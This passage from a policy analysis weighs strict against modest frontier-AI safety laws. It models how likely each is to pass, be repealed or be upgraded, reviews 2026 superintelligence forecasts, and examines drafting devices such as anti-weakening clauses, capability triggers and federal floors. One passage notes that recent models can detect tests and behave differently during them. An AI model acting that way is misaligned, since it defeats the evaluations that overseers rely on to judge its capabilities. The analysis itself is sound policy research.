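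The modest law's repeal rate is close to the 4 to 5% a year that Eric Patashnik gave for new federal programmes. The strict law's rate is five times higher, which is probably too high, since strictness predicted repeal poorly in the previous section's cases. The upgrade rate is the hardest to defend, because no legislature has yet turned its own frontier disclosure law into a strict one.

### Which assumptions matter most

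Changing one or two assumptions at a time shows how much each affects the result.

| What changes | Years until the modest law pulls ahead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 |
| The strict law is no more likely to be repealed than the modest one | 1.7 |
| Lock-in cuts the upgrade rate from 0.10 to 0.02 | 2.2 |
| The strict law has a 40% chance of passing | 2.6 |
| Legislators never upgrade the modest law | 3.2 |
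| Lock-in, and the modest law gives no protection until legislators upgrade it | 5.3 |
| Lock-in, and both laws have the same low repeal rate | 8.7 |

Making the strict law as durable as the modest one changes little by itself. The modest law still overtakes the strict one in less than two years, because it is much more likely to pass and may become strict later. But if lock-in also makes that upgrade unlikely, the strict law stays ahead for almost nine years. So campaigners who fear lock-in have much more reason than others to care whether strict laws are fragile.

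Lock-in could also be temporary. The June draft that Roll Call reported on, for example, would override state frontier AI laws for three years. If Congress left its own law unchanged during that time, the rules would get no stronger, and in this model the strict law would stay ahead for almost exactly three years.

The model favors the modest law by assuming that it keeps its low repeal rate after an upgrade, even though it then imposes the same duties as the strict law. If the upgraded law instead faced the strict law's repeal rate, the modest strategy would be worth 0.122 at ten years, down from 0.292. That is still far more than the strict law's 0.016, and the point where the modest law becomes the better choice barely changes.

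The table also compares whole laws, but Dickens's argument about lost effort depends on how much one group can change each bill's chances. Suppose a group could add one percentage point to either bill's chance of passing. With two years left, that point would be worth about twice as much on the strict bill, because a strict law gives far more protection once passed. In the base case, the strict bill would remain the better choice with up to about four years left. A group that can raise either bill's chances by the same amount should therefore favour the strict one over a wider range of timelines than the first table suggests.

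### Start dates

The model assumes that a law protects people from the day it passes, but most AI laws take effect later. Hashim and colleagues called the 18-month wait for most of the SAFE AI Act's measures the draft's biggest problem. In the base case, a strict law that gives no protection for that long loses its lead. By the time it takes effect, it is worth 0.137, compared with 0.174 for the modest law.

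With lock-in, the strict law would still start out ahead, but its lead would last only about eight months. If the modest law also gave no protection of its own, the lead would last almost four years.

The SAFE AI draft's emergency powers would provide some protection in the first 18 months. In the base case, the strict law would lead at any point in that period only if those powers gave more than half of its full protection. That seems optimistic, because an official can halt a model only after learning that it is dangerous, and the draft's routine government tests, which might reveal the danger, would mostly start later.

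In the release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer, one of the draft bill's sponsors, urged Congress to act swiftly but said he and his colleagues were still seeking advice on the text. Even if the bill became law at the end of June 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until the end of 2028.

Modest laws can be much faster. SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it. But New York's law will take just over a year to start, and Illinois's requirements for safety frameworks and audits will take almost 18 months.

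The Illinois delay applies to both the modest duty to publish frameworks and the stricter duty to commission independent audits, but it matters more for the audits. California already requires developers to publish frameworks, so Illinois loses little by waiting for those. None of the three state laws requires an independent audit before 2028. The wait has a practical purpose, since Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that qualified auditors will be scarce at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or have financial ties to the developers.

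A campaigner who expects dangerous AI within two years might therefore do more good by bringing forward a strict bill's start date than by toughening its standards. If the strict law started six months after passing instead of 18, it would again be slightly ahead of a modest one in the second half of the first year.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters thought the critical period could start very soon. Paul Christiano, who used to lead AI safety work at the government institute now called CAISI, said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over in the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

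The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had recently shortened his own forecast. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His main reason was that AI might soon automate the research that improves it. He cited a finding by METR, an independent evaluation group, that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI in its research.

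Patel's change of mind is notable because he had spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI's weak ability to learn limited its usefulness at work (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was also moving his estimate closer. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) reported that Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence in two to three years. He defines it as human-level ability across a broad range of mental tasks.

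In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI research would accelerate itself and produce extreme superintelligence within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo also thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median date for this was 2040.

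They disagreed mainly about whether better AI could keep making AI research faster without much more computing power or new data. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to be confident. Kokotajlo expected automated researchers to speed up progress and quickly overcome weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of training data. Even Erdil's lower estimate leaves a substantial chance that the critical period starts before a law passed in 2027 has been in force for long.

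These dates only approximate the start of the critical period. The danger could come earlier, because an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon without matching the best experts in every field. It could also come later, if superintelligent systems turn out to be easier to control than Christiano fears.

### How much to trust the forecasts

Past forecasts give some reason to take the earlier dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and events they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

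Some of the largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

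Todd's comparison isn't a reason for campaigners to shorten every forecast by the same amount. It covers only a year and a half, and mathematics is easier for AI than many other fields because a computer can check a proof. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by then. Better scores may not immediately enable AI to cause a disaster, because someone would still have to obtain materials, get past security or control machines.

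A campaigner who is unsure when the critical period will start can also average over the possible dates. Suppose there is a one in three chance that it starts six months after a law passes and a two in three chance that it starts after ten years. In the base case, the modest law is then worth 0.238 on average and the strict law 0.070. The modest law has the higher average because its advantage at ten years is much larger than the strict law's at six months.

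If lock-in makes an upgrade unlikely and the modest law gives no protection of its own, the modest law's average value falls to 0.054, and the strict law is the better choice. Two campaigners who agree about when dangerous AI will arrive could still back different bills if one expects legislators to strengthen a modest law and the other doesn't.

But the strict law is the better choice in that case mainly because it would help if the danger came after six months. With an 18-month delay and no emergency powers, its average value would fall to 0.011, and the modest law would be the better choice again. Expecting dangerous AI very soon is therefore a good reason to back a strict law only if that law can also pass and take effect very soon.

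### What delay costs in climate policy

Climate researchers have studied a similar choice in more detail. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer model of the American economy and energy system to compare two routes to the same long-term cuts in emissions. One route starts with a carbon price, while the other starts with subsidies for clean energy and adds the carbon price later.

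Subsidies achieved a lot at first. Wei Peng, one of the researchers, reports in *What About Emissions?* that widespread subsidies would put energy emissions in 2030 at 32% below their 2015 level. The effect of subsidies then weakened as clean technology matured, because they make clean energy cheaper without forcing anyone to stop using coal, oil or gas. The government still needed roughly the same carbon price later.

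The cost of waiting depended on how long the wait was. Peng compares three paths with one that uses a carbon price from the start:

| Path | Extra carbon price needed in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Subsidies first, carbon price within 10 years | 11% |
| Subsidies first, carbon price after 20 years | Up to 40% |
| Stop-start subsidies, then a late carbon price | 67% |

A ten-year delay was therefore fairly cheap, and Peng thinks it could be worthwhile if the subsidies build political support and improve technology. A longer delay was much more expensive and relied more on removing carbon dioxide from the air, a technology that is still uncertain. Stop-start subsidies were the worst because they also achieved less in the early years. Congress cut much of the Inflation Reduction Act after three years, and Peng considers the act an example of a sequence that stopped partway.

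The climate results support the first-step strategy only if the first policy lasts and the second arrives reasonably soon. They also give a reason to doubt that weak measures will achieve what strict ones would.

However, delay is probably much riskier for AI than for climate policy. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, so a government that starts late can make deeper cuts and still keep total emissions the same. But if an AI disaster kills many people before a strict law takes effect, a stricter law the next year can't undo it. A ten-year delay, which Peng finds tolerable for climate policy, could cover the whole critical period for AI.

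Subsidies also achieve much more on their own than AI disclosure laws are likely to. Even the stop-start subsidies left emissions 24% lower in 2030 than in 2015, while the modest AI law's score of 0.15 is only a guess. The energy model calculates only what the carbon price would have to be, so we still need other evidence on whether subsidies would make voters or companies more willing to accept one.

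### What the model leaves out

A frightening incident can quickly change a bill's chances. Representative Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan finally joined him and, according to the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. If another shock doubled the strict law's chance of passing to 40%, that law would stay ahead of the modest one for about two and a half years. But a shock would probably also make legislators more willing to strengthen an existing law. If it doubled the rate of such upgrades too, the strict law would stay ahead for less than two years.

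The possibility of a shock also makes waiting more attractive than it is in the model. A group that spends all its resources on a strict bill in a quiet year may have none left when a shock makes legislators willing to pass it. But if the group expects only a year before the critical period, it has too little time to save its resources for a shock.

The safety movement can also back both bills. If different groups campaign for each law and passing one doesn't affect the other's chances, the combined expected protection with two years left is about 0.29, compared with 0.19 for the modest law alone. The benefit would be smaller if the groups competed for the same donors and legislators, or if moderates decided that one AI law was enough.

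The model also treats the critical period as a single day, but a disaster could happen at any time over several years. Christiano thought there was already a serious risk in the following six to 12 months. If the risk were spread evenly over the two years after passage, average protection would be 0.157 under the strict law and 0.152 under the modest one. Over ten years, the modest law would provide more than three times as much protection as the strict law.

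This calculation still assumes that each year is equally dangerous. If the risk were much higher in the first year, perhaps because developers had not yet learned to control a new kind of system, early protection would matter more. If danger kept growing as AI improved, a law that became stronger over time would have a larger advantage.

Finally, the model leaves out the harm the rules themselves could do. A strict law might delay useful medicines or products, and these losses would grow the longer the law was in force without a disaster to prevent. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argued that the danger of stopping AI too much was tiny compared with the danger of stopping it too little. Grace thought that badly designed rules would often just slow development by accident, which would do little harm, and that society was unlikely to abandon such a valuable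 technology for very long. Someone who shares Erdil's median date of 2040 may give the losses more weight, because a strict law passed in 2027 could cause them for over a decade before anyone needed its protection.

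## Ways to write strict rules that last

The model in the previous section had a fixed repeal rate for strict laws, but a law's drafters have some control over that rate. Campaigners who take a third position think careful drafting can make strict rules last longer, or let mild ones become strict later, which would reduce the trade-off between strictness and durability.

Protective clauses make a strict law harder to pass, because opponents will bargain over them. Suppose they cut the law's repeal rate from 0.25 to 0.10 a year but also lower its chance of passing from 20% to 16%. They would then be worth including only if the critical period starts more than about a year and a half after passage. If it starts five years after passage, the clauses would raise the strict law's expected protection from 0.057 to 0.097, still far below the modest law's 0.264.

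### Clauses against weakening

The Energy Department sets minimum efficiency standards for American household appliances. The governing statute (42 U.S.C. 6295(o)) allows it to tighten a standard but forbids amendments that let a product use more energy.

A dispute over air conditioners tested the clause. In January 2001, as President Clinton left office, the department issued a standard of 13 SEER, a measure of how much cooling a unit provides over a season for the electricity it uses. The Bush administration replaced it with 12 SEER in May 2002. Both were stricter than the standard then in force. According to Columbia Law School's *NRDC v. Abraham*, the department argued that it could decide when the clause started to apply, and could lower any standard that had not yet taken effect.

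Environmental and consumer groups sued, along with several states, including California and New York (*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham*, Second Circuit, 2004). The court ruled that once the department had published the 13 SEER rule, it could not adopt a lower standard, according to the department's account in the Federal Register (2004). As a result, required efficiency rose by 30% from January 2006 (*13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps*). Manufacturers and the department threatened to appeal but gave up (BuildingGreen, *Air-Conditioner SEER 13 Standard Now Final*, 2004).

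The ruling matters for AI because it protected a strict rule during the vulnerable period before companies had to comply. A clause that applied only after the start date would not have protected the rule during that period.

A similar clause in the Clean Air Act protects older safeguards when the government changes how it measures pollution. In 1997, the EPA replaced a one-hour ozone standard with an eight-hour one. The D.C. Circuit (2009) held that the agency had arbitrarily dropped a safeguard while carrying out the change and had violated the Act's provision against backsliding. An AI agency will probably have to replace its tests often, so a clause would need to cover changes in testing too.

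A determined government can get around the appliance clause, because the clause binds the department but not Congress. In May 2025 Congress and President Trump used a law that lets Congress overturn new regulations by simple majority to cancel several recent efficiency rules, including those for tankless gas water heaters and commercial refrigerators.

The department can also change a definition while the limit stays the same. Federal law limits a showerhead to 2.5 gallons of water a minute, and officials used to count all the nozzles in a shower together. In 2020 the first Trump administration decided to count each nozzle separately, which would let a shower with four nozzles use 10 gallons a minute. The Biden administration reversed this, and in April 2025 Trump ordered the department to undo that reversal.

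That same spring, the department proposed withdrawing or loosening standards for many other products. Environmental groups replied that the clause forbids this. The clause gives them a legal argument, but a court still has to accept it, and a lawsuit can take years. The air-conditioner case took about 20 months from the withdrawal to the ruling, which is a long time if the critical period is close.

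An AI clause would also be harder to apply. A judge can tell that 12 is less than 13, but AI safety has no single scale. If an agency replaced a test before release with continuous monitoring afterwards, experts could reasonably disagree about whether the agency had weakened the rule. Drafters could avoid some of these arguments by protecting things a court can measure, such as how often audits happen, how quickly companies must report incidents and how large the fines are.

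California's Proposition 24 goes further because it limits the legislature. In 2018 legislators passed a privacy law to persuade campaigners to withdraw a ballot measure. Companies then lobbied to weaken the law, so the campaigners proposed a new measure, Proposition 24, which voters approved in 2020. Legislators can amend it by a simple majority if the change furthers its purpose of protecting privacy, but they need another public vote to weaken it. California's constitution makes this possible by protecting laws that voters pass directly.

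But Proposition 24 could not make the agency it created adopt strict rules. In 2025 the agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions after pressure from companies and Governor Newsom. Voters in New York and Illinois also can't pass ordinary laws by ballot measure. And where ballot measures are available, industry can use them too. On the same day as Proposition 24, Californians approved Proposition 22, which ride-hailing companies had funded to keep their drivers classed as contractors. Changing it takes a seven-eighths vote of the legislature. AI developers could pay for a similar campaign to protect a weak safety law.

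### Triggers

Legislators can also pass a strict duty now that applies only when a model reaches a stated capability. In AI policy this is called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this must make sure users can't easily get such help from it.

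A trigger lets legislators who disagree about when AI models will become dangerous vote for the same bill. A senator who thinks dangerous models are decades away gives up little by supporting it, while a colleague who expects them next year gets a strict rule passed into law.

Dormant laws can last a long time. In 2005 South Dakota passed a law that would ban most abortions, but only if the Supreme Court allowed states to do so. The ban took effect in June 2022, on the day the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. But everyone could see that the condition had been met, and the ban had well-organised supporters in the state throughout those 17 years.

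If a rule's trigger is a model's capability, someone has to measure that capability, and others have to believe the result. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that this gets harder as models improve. When a company keeps a simple system secret, a government can fix that by forcing disclosure. But recent models can detect tests and behave differently during them, and Rost thinks even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve that problem. The argument rests on one person's ratings of six existing arrangements, which Rost presents as hypotheses, but the testing problem is well established.

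Developers may also choose easy tests or stop testing early if a bad result means months of delay. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a proposal to use private assessors would require building that industry from scratch. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent. But they would answer to the president, so a president who opposed the rule could decline to find that any model had met the condition.

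Whether officials recognise the danger in time matters a great deal in the previous section's model. If adding a trigger doubled the strict law's chance of passing to 40%, but officials had only a 50% chance of doing so, expected protection would be unchanged.

Drafters could make the measurement problem less serious by using something easier to measure, such as computing power, though a fixed number goes out of date. The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI limit the inputs to development as well as the growth of capabilities, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Drafters could later use those figures to set a trigger for automated research.

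A law could also put the burden of proof on the developer. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of knowledge about weapons. A statute could require every developer to do the same when its tests are inconclusive.

Congress has also written triggers that take effect when an agency fails to act. In 1984, when many members distrusted the Reagan administration's EPA, Congress passed a staged ban on dumping untreated hazardous waste on land. Each stage would start on a fixed date unless the EPA had set treatment standards by then. Companies that needed to dispose of waste therefore wanted the EPA to finish its work, and it issued the last main set of standards as the final deadline arrived in May 1990. By contrast, under the CAISI proposal that the institute studied, developers could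 release a model if the testers missed their deadline. If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, developers would have a reason to lobby for a well-staffed agency.

Even with better measurement, a dormant rule would have few defenders among companies. Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule have less reason to fight it, but nobody pays to comply with a duty that may never apply. Opposition would probably become strongest just as a model approached the trigger. Requiring developers to build secure facilities and run regular tests before the trigger is reached would help, but it would also make the bill harder to pass.

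### Powers to tighten later

A mild law can authorise an agency to raise the law's requirements without a new vote in Congress. The appliance statute does this, and it also bars the agency from loosening a standard, so each new standard becomes the minimum for the next. Without such a clause, a hostile agency can use the same power to weaken the rules, as the EPA did when it cut back toxic release reports in 2006.

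A rule's wording affects whether officials can later loosen it, as the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows. The bill would have had a new official in the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, review them at least once a year, and make whatever updates seemed "necessary or appropriate". The official could have made the requirements looser as well as stricter, although they would always have had to cover certain subjects, such as cybersecurity and how the developer decides whether to release a model.

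The official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determined which companies were covered, but could not lower them. This is a drawback for someone who wants the rules to tighten over time, because the official could only narrow the law's coverage. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back. The bill even directed the official to consider improvements in efficiency, although such improvements are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

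Legislators often have political reasons for limiting an agency's power. Winter and Bullock explain that early versions of SB 1047 made it easier for officials to update the definition of a covered model. Legislators later added the $100 million cost threshold, probably to reassure startups that the bill would never reach them. Rep. Trahan's office described the FRONTIER Act's rulemaking power as "narrow". Courts may also object if an agency makes decisions of great economic importance without clear authority from Congress, so a vague grant of power could fail the first time the agency tries to use it.

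The July bill had another way of keeping its tests current. The largest developers would have had to hire licensed verification organisations, which would explain in advance how their methods would keep up with new models and could lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports this approach, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Competition among verifiers could improve testing, but it could also reward the most lenient ones, because developers choose and pay them. The bill's rules on conflicts of interest would have depended on the same official who issued the licences.

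An agency that dislikes its own law can quietly weaken it by missing deadlines. The Energy Department has to review most appliance standards at least every six years, and in 2020 states and environmental groups sued it over missed deadlines for about 25 kinds of product. The FRONTIER Act would have given state attorneys general a similar role by letting them sue developers for up to $1 million per day of violation. But if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have had to stop until the federal case ended. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could therefore have stalled a state's case by bringing a weak one of its own. Letting both cases continue would prevent that, but the company would face more litigation.

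### Federal floors

The minimum wage is an example of a federal floor. Congress has not raised the federal rate of $7.25 an hour since 2009, but about 30 states now require more. If the federal law had been a ceiling, workers in those states would have had to wait for Congress. A weak federal floor can still become permanent, but it does much less damage than a weak ceiling would.

It also protects against changes of government in Washington, because California could still enforce its own rules if a new administration stopped enforcing the federal ones. Most frontier developers are based in California, so one stricter state law could cover much of the industry.

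A floor needs careful wording because courts can strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one, even if Congress never expressly overrode state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal rule had let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not sue under local law over a missing airbag, because such lawsuits would have removed that choice. It ruled this way even though the federal statute said that obeying federal standards did not excuse companies from ordinary liability. An AI law that lets developers choose their own safeguards could face the same argument, so Congress would have to say plainly that it does not intend to protect that choice from stricter state rules.

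State rules are also safer if they don't need federal permission. For decades California set stricter vehicle emission limits through waivers from the EPA. In June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling three of them, including the one that allowed the state's plan to end sales of new petrol cars. California sued, but in the meantime carmakers had little reason to prepare for rules that might never return.

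The main drawback is political, because a floor offers little to the companies and Republicans who want a single national standard. A compromise could override state laws only on matters where different rules add no safety, such as the format of incident reports, and leave states free to demand more audits or block a model.

### What protection costs

Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that the groups behind a new agency know they may soon lose power, so they limit what later politicians can do to it, for instance through detailed procedures, fixed terms for its leaders or independence from the president. Their opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for procedures that make the agency slow or easy to challenge. Moe concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

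One of Moe's examples is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. Consumer groups won a commission outside the president's direct control, and business groups won a requirement that it normally invite outsiders to write its safety standards. That requirement slowed the work so much that Congress dropped it in 1981. The commission's independence also proved weaker than it looked. In 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand while their lawsuit continued.

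An AI licensing agency could easily end up hard to abolish but too slow to examine a model before its release. This might happen if sponsors insist on fixed terms and strict procedures, while developers get long comment periods and several stages of appeal. A campaigner who has to choose might do better with a less protected agency that can act within days.

Rui de Figueiredo (2002), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, asked which groups would accept these costs. In his model, parties that expect to hold power often can refrain from protecting their policies against each other, since each would suffer if the other did the same. A group that rarely wins has more reason to protect its policies when it gets the chance, even if they work less well as a result. AI safety campaigners could easily be in that position after a disaster, with a few months of influence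 and little hope of getting it back. They would then be most tempted to protect their law when they had little idea which rules would work.

Mistakes in a strict law can last as long as its benefits. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, with no exception for tiny amounts. Chemists later learned to detect much smaller traces, so the ban came to cover risks that regulators considered negligible. The EPA tried to make an exception for pesticide residues, but a court ruled in 1992 that the law did not allow one. Congress did not change the rule for pesticides until 1996. AI tests will probably improve much faster than chemical tests did, so a law that required a fixed response to a particular test result could become absurd within a year or two.

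One partial remedy is for the law to protect a rule's aim rather than its method. A law could let the agency replace any test or safeguard if independent experts found that the substitute gave at least as much protection. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but would also make it easier for a hostile agency to weaken the rule by appointing agreeable experts.

None of these devices can fully protect a federal statute from Congress, because a legislature generally cannot bind its successors. By an ordinary vote, it can repeal even a law that forbids its own repeal. In December 2026 Trump signed a law that narrows the conditions for a full environmental review of energy projects, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026). It changed a system more than half a century old. The bill passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 and the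 House by 249 to 176, as News From The States' *US House clears bill to streamline federal environmental permitting* (2026) reported. Many Democrats thought it weakened environmental protection, while supporters wanted projects to start sooner. Drafting can increase the number of steps needed to weaken a law, but the law still needs enough legislators to vote to defend it.

A later government can also misuse a lasting system. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, studies governments that use AI in decisions such as who receives a benefit. To make those decisions easy to check, officials create stable criteria and records of what passes review. A later government with different aims can study these and learn how to abuse its power undetected. In Peterson's formal model, once officials can no longer break the rules openly, making the system both easier to audit and more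 standardised can increase the risk of such abuse.

Peterson's model doesn't cover rules for AI developers, but a licensing system could have a similar weakness. A government that wanted to punish a company could ask for one more test or reopen an old finding, and every step would look like ordinary safety work. It could also use the same procedures to approve a company it favoured. Quick court appeals and published reasons for each decision would make such abuse harder, though they would also give developers more ways to delay a justified refusal.
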